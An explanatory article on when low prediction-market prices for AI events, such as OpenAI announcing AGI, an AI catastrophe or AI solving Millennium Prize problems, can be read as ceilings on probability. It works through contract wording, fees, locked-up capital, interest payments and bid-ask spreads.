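# Reading low market prices on AI catastrophe and early AI breakthroughs as upper bounds

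## What a low price on an AI question is, and the case for reading it as an upper bound

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A yes contract pays one dollar if a stated event occurs by a stated date and nothing otherwise, and a no contract pays in the opposite case. A yes contract would be worth a dollar if the event were certain and nothing if it were impossible, so people commonly read a price of 15 cents as a 15% chance. Traders now bet on which company will have the best AI model next month, whether a company will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system as smart as a person) by a given year, and whether AI will cause a disaster.

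Contracts on the more dramatic AI outcomes tend to be cheap, and many observers treat a low price as a ceiling on the probability. If a contract on an AI catastrophe trades at 3 cents, they infer that the probability is at most 3%, because cheap contracts have generally cost more than they were worth. If q is the price as a fraction of a dollar and p is the probability, this upper-bound reading is the inference that p ≤ q. There is a real case for this inference, but it is easy to take it further than the case supports.

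### What is on sale

The clearest AI example is a set of contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has attained AGI. They trade on Kalshi, one of the two largest prediction exchanges, and differ only in their deadlines. On 3 April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from a crypto wallet whose users can trade Kalshi's contracts, listed 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% for one before 2028 and 44% for one before 2030. The prices have to rise with the deadline because an announcement in 2026 would make all three contracts pay. Subtracting each price from the next gives 11 points for an announcement during 2027 and 18 points for one in 2028 or 2029. The remaining 56 points are for no announcement before 2030.

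These contracts all trade at 15 cents or more, so none is a longshot, which here means a contract below 10 cents. Cheaper contracts are easy to find on Polymarket, the other large exchange. Orrery's *Will OpenAI launch a token before 2027?* tracks a bet on whether OpenAI will issue a crypto token. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offers a separate contract for each range of values at which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, might go public. Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi in 2025* records trading in an earlier version of the AGI announcement bet.

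| Contract on Polymarket | Price of yes | Date of price | Closes | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches a token | 3 cents | 18 May 2026 | 31 Dec 2026 | $20 in 24 hours |
| Anthropic debuts at $2.00–2.25 trillion | 7 cents (midpoint) | 4 Nov 2026 | 31 Dec 2027 | $52,326 in total |
| Anthropic debuts at $2.50 trillion or more | 0.3 cents (to buy) | 4 Nov 2026 | 31 Dec 2027 | $12,378 in total |
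| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2025 | 0.1 cents (late trades) | 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | $358,000 in total |

### How the price comes about

Traders set these prices by posting offers, either a bid (the most they will pay) or an ask (the least they will accept). The list of open offers is the order book, and a trade happens when someone accepts one of them. The exchange creates new contracts in pairs. If one trader will pay 3 cents for yes and another will pay 97 cents for no, the exchange gives each of them a contract and holds the dollar until the outcome is settled, then pays it to the winner. Selling yes at 3 cents is therefore the same bet as buying no at 97. The buyer of yes risks 3 cents to win 97, while the seller ties up 97 cents to win 3, and a good part of the upper-bound argument depends on this asymmetry.

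The displayed price is usually the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, according to an analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026). For a cheap contract, the midpoint can hide a wide spread. Polymarket displayed 7% for an Anthropic debut at $2.00 to $2.25 trillion when yes cost 11.1 cents and no cost 96.8 cents. Buying no at 96.8 cents amounts to selling yes at 3.2 cents, so the 7% was the middle of a range from 3.2 to 11.1. Buying both sides would have cost 107.9 cents for a guaranteed dollar. For the top bracket, the two sides together cost only 100.1 cents.

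When an upper bound is taken from a wide order book, q should be the ask. The reason to think that p cannot be far above the price is that traders would otherwise buy the contract, and buyers pay the ask. If the true chance of the $2.00 to $2.25 trillion bracket were 9%, it would be above the displayed figure, but nobody could expect to profit by buying at 11.1 cents.

Open interest, the value of the contracts that people currently hold, is a better measure of the money behind a price than volume, which counts every trade since the contract opened. The same contract can change hands many times. For the bet on an AGI announcement by the end of 2025, Struct lists 5,290 transactions by 1,000 traders, or about $68 of volume per transaction. In one late pair of trades, one holder gave up 1,750 yes contracts for $1.75 and another gave up 1,750 no contracts for about $1,750. Together they received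 exactly the $1 per pair that the exchange holds, so the exchange apparently cancelled the pairs and paid both holders. Such a trade adds to volume even though it takes money out of the market.

### Real money, play money and polls

Kalshi and Polymarket deal in real money, most of it on subjects other than AI. By Asterisk's count, sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. Dozens of markets track AI, with $25 million of volume on which laboratory will have the top model on a given date. The exchanges also differ in who decides a payout. Kalshi's rule for the AGI ladder names OpenAI itself as the source for the outcome. Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027 stood at 12% on 3 June 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists the contract's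 arbiter as UMA's Optimistic Oracle, a blockchain system in which a proposed outcome stands unless somebody disputes it.

Manifold works like an exchange but uses play money, and its users write the questions. Metaculus has no trading; participants submit probabilities, and the site combines them into a forecast. The case for an upper bound depends on traders using real money, so it covers only the real-money exchanges, even though people often quote the numbers from all these sites side by side. No seller had to tie up 97 cents to produce a Metaculus forecast of 3%, so this argument gives no reason to think the figure is too high. It is unsettled whether the real-money prices are more accurate. The writer in Asterisk, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, found too few shared questions to compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold and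 Metaculus.

Comparisons across sites also tend to mix up different events. When The Information surveyed the odds, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while traders on Manifold gave even odds that AGI would arise before or after 2036. The Kalshi and Polymarket prices are for an announcement by one company, but Manifold's date is for the arrival of the technology, whoever builds it.

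### The argument for a ceiling

The argument starts from the favorite-longshot bias, a pattern researchers first documented at racetracks. Cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply, and expensive ones win more often. Suppose a thousand unrelated yes contracts cost 3 cents each and pay $1 if they win. If the prices were right, about 30 would win. If only 20 do, someone who bought all thousand spent $30 and got $20 back, losing a third of their money. Someone who bought the thousand no contracts at 97 cents spent $970 and collected $980, so the same pricing error earned them about 1%.

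Written out, the case for the upper-bound reading goes like this:

1. Cheap contracts, taken together, cost more than they are worth.
2. Sellers who notice this do not correct it, because fees and idle capital eat up what they would gain.
3. People who are unusually confident in the event, or who enjoy holding the bet, keep buying yes.
4. Therefore p is at most q.

Premise 1 contains the evidence. Premises 2 and 3 explain how the overpricing could last even though everyone in the business has heard of it. They also supply a mechanism, which a statistical regularity alone would lack. It is much easier for traders to push a price up from 3 cents than to push it down. If the true probability is 6%, a buyer at 3 cents can expect to double the stake. If the event is impossible, a seller must lock up 97 cents until the closing date to make 3, which is barely worth the trouble. Most of the errors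 that survive should therefore be on the high side.

That is a good argument, but it assumes that somebody well informed has looked at the contract. According to Orrery, the price of the OpenAI token bet fell by 1.6 points over a day in which $20 changed hands, and by 5.3 points over the week. It is hard to believe that informed buyers had looked for a bargain at that price and found none. The Asterisk analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket gives this worry some support. It found that among markets lasting 90 days or more, those with higher volume were more accurate, though it found no significant relationship among shorter markets. The prices of thinly traded, long-dated contracts therefore deserve the least trust, and thin trading can leave a price too low as well as too high.

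The argument also assumes that a dollar received after the event is worth as much as any other dollar. That assumption is harmless for a bet on a token launch but may be badly wrong for a bet on a catastrophe. If it is wrong, the bargain hunters the argument relies on have less reason to buy.

### Three claims in one conclusion

Even with all three premises granted, "p is at most q" can stand for claims of quite different strength.

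The weakest version of the upper-bound reading is that, across a whole class of cheap contracts, the probabilities are on average lower than the prices. This is the favorite-longshot bias, and researchers can test for it using records of resolved contracts. Many individual contracts can still be underpriced. If ninety of a hundred 3-cent contracts have a true probability of 1% and the other ten have a true probability of 12%, an average of 2.1 will pay out. The class is then worth 30% less than its price, but the ten likelier contracts are each worth four times what they cost.

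Cheap contracts lose money as a class, but this doesn't show that a particular contract is overpriced unless it is typical of the class or there is separate evidence about it. Asterisk gives an example from 2021, when Kalshi ran weekly contracts on COVID-19 numbers, with an average volume of only $8,000 per market. One contract, on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 for the week ending 28 December, traded at 3% one week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved yes. A single win does not prove that 3% was too low, since events with a 3% chance do happen, but the analysis counts it among several big misses in those markets. Someone who bets on an early AI breakthrough is likewise expecting a sudden change that arrives before many traders have paid attention.

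The strongest claim, and usually the one that people want, is that q caps the risk of the event they care about. Call that event E. Its probability splits into two parts, the chance that E happens and the contract pays, and the chance that E happens and the contract does not pay. Only the first part has p as its ceiling. So if p ≤ q, what follows is

P(E) ≤ q + P(E happens and the contract does not pay),

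and the price carries no information about the size of the last term. It vanishes only if E would always trigger a payout.

AGI could clearly arrive without the contracts on the AGI ladder paying, because another company could get there before OpenAI, or OpenAI could get there and not announce it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports that at a press briefing on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of AGI that "for me personally, I do think we're there". Somebody who agrees with him believes that AGI has already arrived, but the contract depends on whether OpenAI has announced it, and a personal opinion from its president is at best a borderline case. OpenAI could also announce AGI that most researchers would not recognise as AGI, and then the contract would pay without the event having happened.

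### A contract at 3 cents

All the adjustments use the same example. A yes contract costs 3 cents and closes in four years, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere. On the upper-bound reading, the event has at most a 3% chance of happening by the closing date, or about 0.76% a year if the risk is the same every year. A dollar invested elsewhere grows to about $1.17 over the four years. If the exchange pays no interest on the money it holds, the outside return, R, is that $1.17, and sellers have little incentive to trade, because the 97 cents they tie up to win 3 would have earned about 16 cents elsewhere.

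Anyone who wants to use those 3 cents as a ceiling has five things to find out.

1. What does the contract pay on, and would the feared or hoped-for event trigger the payout?
2. How much of the price is a floor, a level below which nobody gains by selling yes even if the event is impossible?
3. By how much have contracts like this one been overpriced in the past, and who was buying them?
4. What would a dollar be worth to its holder in a world where the event had happened?
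5. Does a correction learned from resolved contracts, most of them short-lived and few of them about AI, hold for a four-year AI question?

Fees, idle capital and past overpricing are mostly reasons to put the probability below 3%, but the contract's wording and the value of a payout can be reasons to put it higher.

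## Checking what the contract pays on

A market price applies to the resolution criterion, the written rule that decides whether the contract pays. Anyone using the price to learn about another event should write that event next to the criterion, then list the ways the event could happen without the criterion being met, and the ways the criterion could be met without the event happening.

Suppose the 3-cent contract pays if, within four years, a national government publishes a finding that an AI system caused at least 10,000 deaths. Most people who look up the price care about the deaths, not the finding. The contract could pay nothing even if the disaster happens, because the government publishes its finding too late, blames the human operators, or keeps its conclusions secret. (A large enough disaster could also leave nobody to collect, which is a separate problem.) The contract could also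 pay without the disaster, if a government blamed an AI system for deaths that had another cause.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways the four years could go and the price is exactly right, so the contract pays in 30 of them. In 5 of those 30, the government has wrongly blamed AI, and in the other 25 the disaster happens. If the disaster also happens in another 25 cases without a payout, its probability is 5%, although the contract has only a 3% chance of paying. The price does not cap the part of P(E), the event's probability, that comes from those last 25 cases.

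To get a ceiling on P(E), let c be the probability of a payout if the event happens, and let f be the probability that the contract pays out and the event doesn't happen. Then p = c × P(E) + f, so P(E) = (p − f) / c. In the example, c is one half and f is 0.5%, which gives 5% again.

If p is at most q, then P(E) is at most q/c. Leaving out f is safe because including it could only lower this upper bound. At a price of 3 cents, the bound is 3.3% when c is 90%, 6% when c is 50% and 30% when c is 10%. When c is 3%, the bound reaches 100%, so the price no longer limits P(E).

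Nobody knows c exactly, but delays alone often put an upper limit on it. Suppose government findings take two years to appear. If the disaster is equally likely in each of the four years, half of the possible disasters come too late for the contract to pay, so c is at most 50%. Someone who expects AI systems to become more dangerous over time might instead assume that the risk grows in proportion to the time elapsed. Then only a quarter of the risk falls in the first two years, so c is at most 25% and the ceiling rises to 12%.

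### The Millennium Prize contracts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. It has awarded one prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture. Kalshi sells contracts on when the next award will come, and Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* listed them in June 2026 at prices from 3% to 58%. The contracts pay only if the institute officially announces an award. A submitted solution doesn't count, nor does a peer-reviewed paper that the institute hasn't verified.

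The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, normally a refereed journal, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept the result. Each contract can therefore pay only on solutions published at least two years before its deadline.

| Kalshi contract: prize awarded | Price, June 2026 | Latest publication date that allows a payout |
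|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 3% | End of 2024 |
| Before 2028 | 13% | End of 2025 |
| Before 2029 | 33% | End of 2026 |
| Before 2030 | 38% | End of 2027 |
| Before 2035 | 58% | End of 2032 |

Even these dates are optimistic, because the institute still has to convene a committee of at least three people after the two years are up. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute didn't announce his prize until 2010.

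By June 2026 the publication dates for the first two contracts had already passed without an accepted solution. Anyone buying at 3 or 13 cents was therefore either betting mainly that the institute would use its discretion to change its rules, or had not read the rules. The 33% contract was the relevant one for estimating the chance that a solution would be published by the end of 2026, but it would pay only if the institute acted about as fast as its rules allow.

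On 8 September, about three months after those prices, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly must stay smooth or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest, is pushed by a smooth outside force and develops a vortex whose speed grows in this way while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

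The proof is probably right, but its status is still provisional. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, told Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that the Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review. Lean only checks a proof of the statement it is given, so people still have to confirm that the statement is the intended one. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written paper do not match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced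 two different proofs.

A second problem, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, appears to have been solved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and no person has read all of it. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, put his confidence at 98 or 99%, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*.

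None of this has made a Kalshi contract pay out. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, which follows the institute's listing as of 23 November, lists both problems as "active", and the institute has awarded no new prize. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* page, in a copy from late November, still includes the two-year condition. The contract for an award before 2027 will almost certainly expire worthless. Selling it at 3 cents was a good trade, and that price may even have been too high, but it was a mistake to read it as a ceiling on the chance of a solution in 2026.

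The early price changes fit this explanation. An April copy of Octagon AI's market summary, which is machine-written and needs some caution, listed 6% for an award before 2027 and 21% for one before 2029. By June the first price had halved and the second had risen to 33%. Both listings predate the proof, so they don't show how traders reacted to it. Trading was also thin, with a volume of about $71,000 across all the deadlines, according to Solflare's *Physics & Math*.

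### Could the prize be awarded without a payout?

Kalshi's rule requires "a positive proof as originally stated" and excludes a counterexample or disproof unless a particular market includes them. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows that smoothness can fail, and the company says the versions of the problem it settled are ones that would result in a disproof. The Clay institute accepts either a proof or a disproof, so it could award the prize for this result while Kalshi has a reason not to pay.

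But OpenAI's claimed result can reasonably be read as a positive proof of something in the original problem statement, with "disproof" only a loose name for it. Fefferman's official statement lists four propositions, and a proof of any one would earn the prize. In two of them, smooth flow can break down, and OpenAI claims to have proved both. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would avoid this dispute, though Alpöge still has to turn his code into something a qualifying outlet will publish.

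The dispute over credit is another obstacle. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on closely related equations and questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. OpenAI denies having seen it. Both groups also relied heavily on methods from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. The institute's rules allow it to include the people behind earlier insights in an award, or to award nothing if it cannot settle the attribution. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize, but that matters less because the institute takes no submissions and Kalshi would still pay if a winner declined the money.

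### Other wordings, disputes and missed deadlines

Polymarket had a looser contract, with about $50,000 of volume according to Struct. It would have paid if the institute announced an award by the end of 2025 "or otherwise that any one of these problems has been solved". It resolved no, according to Orrery's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025?*, and OpenAI's proof arrived a little over eight months later. A record of resolved contracts would show the same result if mathematicians had made no progress.

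With the same wording and a deadline one year later, the contract would probably have ended in a dispute over whether "apparently been settled" counts as an announcement that a problem has been solved. Suppose traders were certain the mathematics was correct but gave a 40% chance that the arbiters would rule that it counts. The fair price would be 40 cents, and someone who read that as the probability of a solution would be off by 60 points. Similarly, a low price can come from traders who think an event is likely but a payout is unlikely.

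The institute's waiting period can also push an award a few months past a contract's deadline. If a journal published the Navier–Stokes proof in March 2027, the two-year wait would end in March 2029, after the contract for an award before 2029 had expired. The contract for an award before 2030 could still pay. When a market offers several deadlines, it helps to check how steeply the price rises from one to the next before taking comfort from a low price on the earliest.

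Users of the play-money site Manifold asked more directly about AI. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025. It requires that the AI work autonomously and that the solution either appear in a peer-reviewed paper or be accepted by the institute. *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* stood at 35% and requires journal publication but no recognition from the institute. A third question, about Navier–Stokes alone, stood at 13% in March 2026. It resolves yes only if a particular team connected with Google DeepMind publishes the solution, so OpenAI's proof does not count.

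The autonomy requirement is the hardest of these to apply. When a trader on Manifold asked what would happen if an AI played a major role but a human got the prize, the answer was that no human could provide any part of the solution. OpenAI's agents wrote the proof, but its staff moved agents from other problems to this one, gave them an earlier result about a related equation and used a coding tool to pass useful ideas between groups. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the staff provided part of the solution by doing this.

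### Announcements of AGI

The contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI have no outside judge like the Clay institute. OpenAI decides when to make the announcement, and there is no agreed test of whether it is right. The price can therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the chance that AGI arrives, since OpenAI could announce AGI before building it or build it without announcing it.

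A company that doesn't have AGI might announce it anyway to attract customers and investors or get ahead of a rival. If it chooses its own definition, it can pick one that its current model meets. The labs already seek publicity for their systems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having turned difficult mathematics into "an unusual form of marketing".

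A developer might also have AGI and not announce it. An announcement could attract regulators, alarm the public or show competitors what is possible. Progress might also be too gradual for any particular day to seem right for an announcement. OpenAI's conduct this autumn shows how much control a developer has over disclosure. Its Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model, which kept producing proofs privately until the company published more than 700 papers in October. OpenAI later announced a result on another Millennium problem but kept the 1,147-page proof private. These cases are weak evidence that a developer would stay silent for long, though, because OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes result three days after its agents found it, and a rumour about a rival had prompted the work.

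In April, the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 cost 15 cents. Suppose that price was right and that 10 of the 15 points came from worlds in which OpenAI announces AGI without having it. If there is a further 8% chance that AGI arrives unannounced or at another company, the total probability of AGI is 5 + 8 = 13%, slightly below the price. If premature announcements account for only 3 points and the other arrivals for 20, the total is 12 + 20 = 32%. The price is 15 cents in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them.

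### A short checklist

1. Write down the event with its own date, and copy the criterion word for word from the exchange's rules.
2. List everyone who has to act before the contract pays, and find out how long they usually take. Subtract that time from the deadline.
3. Estimate the chance that the event would lead to a payout in time, and divide the price by it.
4. List the ways the contract could pay without the event. Subtract their probability only if there is evidence for it.
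5. Look for words that two honest readers could apply differently, such as "solved", "announced" or "autonomous", and find out who would decide.
6. Compare the price with the next deadline on sale, in case the event is likely to arrive a few months late.

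## What fees and locked-up money do to a small price

Even if a contract is perfectly worded, its price can differ from p, the chance that it pays, because fees and locked-up money discourage sellers. The size of the gap depends on the fees and on what the money could earn elsewhere.

### The range of beliefs a price allows

Take a trader who cares only about the average return, which economists call being risk-neutral, and who will hold the contract until it closes. A yes contract costs q and pays a dollar with probability p, so each dollar spent on yes becomes p/q dollars on average. The same dollar would grow to R elsewhere. The trader therefore buys yes only if

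p/q > R, or p > Rq.

A no contract costs 1 − q and pays with probability 1 − p, so the trader buys no only if

(1 − p)/(1 − q) > R, or p < 1 − R(1 − q).

Anyone whose estimate falls between those limits does nothing. If traders with good information and spare money have looked at the contract and left the price at q, their estimate of p must satisfy

1 − R(1 − q) ≤ p ≤ Rq,

with zero as the lower limit whenever the left side is negative.

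In the running example, R is 1.04⁴, or about 1.17. The upper limit is 1.17 × 3%, or 3.5%. The lower limit works out to minus 13%, which we treat as zero because a probability can't be negative. Even someone certain the event is impossible has no reason to sell yes at 3 cents.

If p is zero, the lowest price at which that person would sell is 1 − 1/R, or 14.5 cents. A four-year contract on an impossible event could therefore trade at any price up to that level without giving this kind of seller a reason to step in. The table repeats the calculation for other closing dates, again assuming that money earns 4% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest.

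| Time to close | R | Price floor | Values of p consistent with a 3-cent price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.003 | 0.3 cents | 2.7% to 3.0% |
| 6 months | 1.020 | 1.9 cents | 1.1% to 3.1% |
| 1 year | 1.040 | 3.8 cents | 0 to 3.1% |
| 4 years | 1.170 | 14.5 cents | 0 to 3.5% |
| 10 years | 1.480 | 32.4 cents | 0 to 4.4% |

Even with one year to run, 3 cents is below the floor. A 3-cent price rules out an impossible event only in roughly the contract's last nine months. Before that, a trader who puts the chance at one in a million and one who puts it at one in forty both choose not to trade, so the price gives almost no information about how small p is.

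Most of the allowed range lies below 3%, which supports the upper-bound reading. But the ceiling is Rq, which is higher than q by half a percentage point over four years and nearly one and a half points over ten. Correcting for wording widens this gap. If the feared event has only a 50% chance of leading to a payout in time, the ceiling on its probability is 3.5% / 0.5 = 7%, compared with 6% when locked-up money is ignored.

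The 3.5% upper bound is slightly too high if the exchange pays holders of "yes" as soon as the event happens. If the event is equally likely at any moment in the four years, they wait two years on average, and the bound drops to about 3.2%. Holders of "no" still can't collect until the deadline has passed.

People also differ in what they can earn elsewhere. Someone who expects 8% a year from shares has an R of 1.36, which puts the ceiling at 4.1% and the floor at 26.5 cents. Among traders with enough money to move the market price, the one with the lowest R sets its limits, because that person is the first to find a trade worthwhile. All of this also assumes a dollar is worth the same to the trader whether or not the event happens.

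### What the exchanges charge

Kalshi's standard fee for C contracts is

0.07 × C × q(1 − q),

rounded up to the next cent, according to *Trading Fees*, a schedule on the website of its US regulator. The 0.07 rate still seems to be the standard one. In a copy from the end of November 2026, Kalshi's *Fee Rounding* works through a purchase at 5.5 cents with a fee of $0.00363825, which is exactly what the formula gives. Some markets have their own rates, as Kalshi's *Fees* warns, so a reader should look up the contract in question.

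At a price of 3 cents, the fee is about 0.2 cents per contract. If a seller buys 100 "no" contracts for $97, the formula gives a total fee of 20.37 cents, which Kalshi rounds up to 21. If the event doesn't happen, the seller gets $100 after four years, having paid $97.21. The profit is $2.79, a return of 2.9%, or 0.7% a year. The same money at 4% a year would have earned $16.51.

On a four-year contract, the fee is much smaller than the lost interest. On a one-month contract the two are closer, at 0.2 cents for the fee and 0.3 cents for the interest. The fee per contract is higher on small orders because it is rounded up. Someone who buys a single contract at 3 cents pays a fee of a full cent, for a total of 4 cents.

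If F is the fee per contract, the buyer's outlay is q + F and the seller's is 1 − q + F, so the allowed range becomes

1 − R(1 − q + F) ≤ p ≤ R(q + F).

For a large order on Kalshi, the ceiling rises from 3.5% to 3.7%, and the floor rises from 14.5 to 15.4 cents.

Polymarket uses the same kind of formula with different rates. Its rate for technology contracts rose from 0.04 to 0.05 on 20 November, and it charges no fee on geopolitics contracts. A contract on an AI disaster might therefore carry a different fee from one on a new model, depending on the category Polymarket puts it in. Fees apply only to takers, who accept offers already on the order book, and not to makers, who post those offers.

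Kalshi charges makers a fee in some markets. The fee used to be a flat quarter of a cent per contract, which, according to the trade publication InGame, was a quarter of the stake for people betting on 1% events. The professional bettor Rufus Peabody complained about the effect on golf tournaments, where most players are longshots. Kalshi then switched makers to the standard formula, with 0.0175 in place of 0.07. Robinhood still charges a flat fee, which InGame lists as 2 cents per contract.

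| Fee rule | Fee at 3 cents | Seller's gain if the event doesn't happen | Ceiling on p, with R at 1.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, geopolitics | none | 3.00 cents | 3.5% |
| Kalshi, maker (where charged) | 0.05 cents | 2.95 cents | 3.6% |
| Polymarket, technology, taker | 0.15 cents | 2.85 cents | 3.7% |
| Kalshi, standard taker | 0.20 cents | 2.80 cents | 3.7% |
| Flat 2 cents | 2.00 cents | 1.00 cent | 5.8% |

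The flat fee weakens the upper-bound reading the most. A buyer who pays 5 cents in total for a 3-cent contract needs a probability of at least 5% to break even, before accounting for the four-year wait.

### Why fees fall hardest on cheap contracts

Suppose 1,000 yes contracts cost 3 cents each, the true probability is exactly 3%, and the exchange charges each side a flat cent per contract. The buyers of yes pay $30 plus $10 in fees and get back $30 on average, so they lose 25% of what they spent. The buyers of no pay $970 plus $10 in fees and get back $970 on average, so they lose about 1%. After fees, the cheap contracts have a much worse return than the expensive ones, even though the price was right.

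Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, models a market where prices can adjust to the fee. The traders in the model dislike risk, their beliefs are spread evenly around the true probability, and without fees the market price equals that probability. A flat fee drives out everyone whose estimate is within the fee of the price. When the price is close to the true probability, these traders have the most accurate beliefs.

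The traders who remain bet in proportion to their expected profit divided by the variance of the bet, a measure of its risk. An extra cent of cost raises a cheap contract's variance by a large proportion. When the price is 10 cents, a yes buyer buys 16% fewer contracts than a no buyer with the same expected profit. At 3 cents, by the same formula, the yes buyer buys about 49% fewer. The price must fall to attract enough buyers, and for the least likely events it ends up about 15% below the true probability. Even at that price, buyers lose about 25% of their outlay after the fee.

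Kalshi's fee formula distorts low prices much less in the model because the fee shrinks along with the price. The cheapest contracts trade only about 3% below their true probability, so a 3-cent price would correspond to a probability of about 3.1%, and their buyers lose about 3.5% after fees. A 7% commission on winnings gives similar results. But when Whelan doubles the rate in Kalshi's formula and charges only the winners, cheap contracts trade slightly above their true probability.

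The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from a model with a particular assumption about how much people disagree. Still, losses after fees don't prove that a price was too high. A study that finds buyers of cheap contracts losing money has to separate what they lost to fees from what they lost by paying more than p.

Delay pushes prices the other way. In a 2013 model by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, which Whelan discusses in a footnote, risk-neutral traders have to wait for their money, and this raises the prices of unlikely events above their probabilities. In the running example, a buyer of yes needs an estimate only half a point above the price, while a seller needs one 16.5 points below it, which would be less than zero. The wait therefore removes sellers and leaves most of the buyers. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found that real prices more than a month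 from closing lean further towards 50% than later ones, though delay may not be the only cause.

### Price steps and the spread

An exchange also limits which prices traders can post. If the smallest step is one cent, moving one step from 3 cents to 2 or 4 changes the implied probability by a third. Nobody can trade below 1 cent, so a contract that pays $1 if a one-in-a-thousand event happens costs at least ten times its expected payout.

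Kalshi has loosened this limit on many contracts. Its *Fixed Point Migration*, updated on 25 November 2026, describes price steps from one cent down to a hundredth of a cent, often finer below 10 cents and above 90. Kalshi sets the steps separately for each market. A 1-cent price is more informative in markets where traders could have posted a price of 0.4 cents and chose not to.

The spread between the best bid and the best ask usually matters more than the step. Suppose the best bid is 2 cents and the best ask is 4 cents, so the displayed price is 3 cents. A buyer who wants the contract now pays 4 cents plus Kalshi's fee of 0.27 cents. Multiplying that total by 1.17 gives a ceiling of 5.0%, compared with the displayed 3%. A seller who accepts the 2-cent bid receives less than 1.9 cents after the fee and has to lock up 98 cents until the close.

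A patient buyer could instead post a bid at 3 cents and avoid the spread and most of the fee. But the order may never fill, or it may fill just after news that makes yes less likely, when others want to sell. A resting order therefore lowers the ceiling only if the buyer can count on getting the contract.

### Interest on open positions

The 14.5-cent floor depends on an exchange that pays nothing on the money it holds. If the exchange pays a yearly rate i and the trader could earn r elsewhere, then over T years

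R = ((1 + r)/(1 + i))ᵀ.

The effect depends on the gap between the two rates. If they are equal, R is 1, the floor disappears, and before fees a price of q is consistent only with p = q.

In mid-November 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.50% annual interest on both cash and open positions, including the collateral behind them. This covered prediction-market positions in general, including AI contracts. Kalshi calculates the interest daily from the last traded prices and pays it monthly. Only eligible users in the United States who keep an average balance of at least $250 can get it, and Kalshi can change the rate at any time.

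If money earns 4% elsewhere, R over four years falls from 1.17 to 1.019. The floor drops from 14.5 cents to 1.9 cents, and a 3-cent price is now consistent with p from 1.1% to 3.1%. Standard fees widen that range to 0.9%–3.3%. The price therefore puts a lower limit on the probability for a trader who gets the interest. For traders abroad or with $100 in the account, who don't get the interest, the range is still 0 to 3.5%.

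Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, the post that launched the scheme, offered 4.05%, but the rate is variable and could change over four years. If a seller expects 3.50% for two years and nothing afterwards, R is 1.09 and the floor is 8.4 cents. A seller who would otherwise hold shares, and expects them to return 8% a year, has a floor of 15.7 cents even with the full four years of interest.

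Polymarket's scheme is narrower. PolyPulse's *Holding Rewards*, a page from a separate tool for Polymarket traders, describes a reward of 4% a year on eligible positions, including those in markets ending at least six months away. A four-year AI contract would meet that condition, and the reward would cancel the outside return in the running example. The page dates from February 2026, so anyone relying on the reward should confirm that Polymarket still pays it on their contract.

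Sharing collateral between contracts should also lower the floor because it frees part of a seller's money, but one study found that it did not reduce losses on longshots.

### Selling before the close

So far we have assumed that the seller waits until the contract closes. In practice, traders can exit their positions early, so some of them can profit from selling yes below the floor.

Suppose a contract on an impossible event costs 10 cents with four years to go. Buying no at 90 cents and holding it to the close would earn less than the money could earn elsewhere. But a trader may expect the excitement to fade and the price to fall to 5 cents within six months. Selling the no at 95 cents would then earn 5.6% in half a year, compared with about 2% elsewhere. If enough people trade on that expectation, the price won't stay at 10 cents, let alone 14.5.

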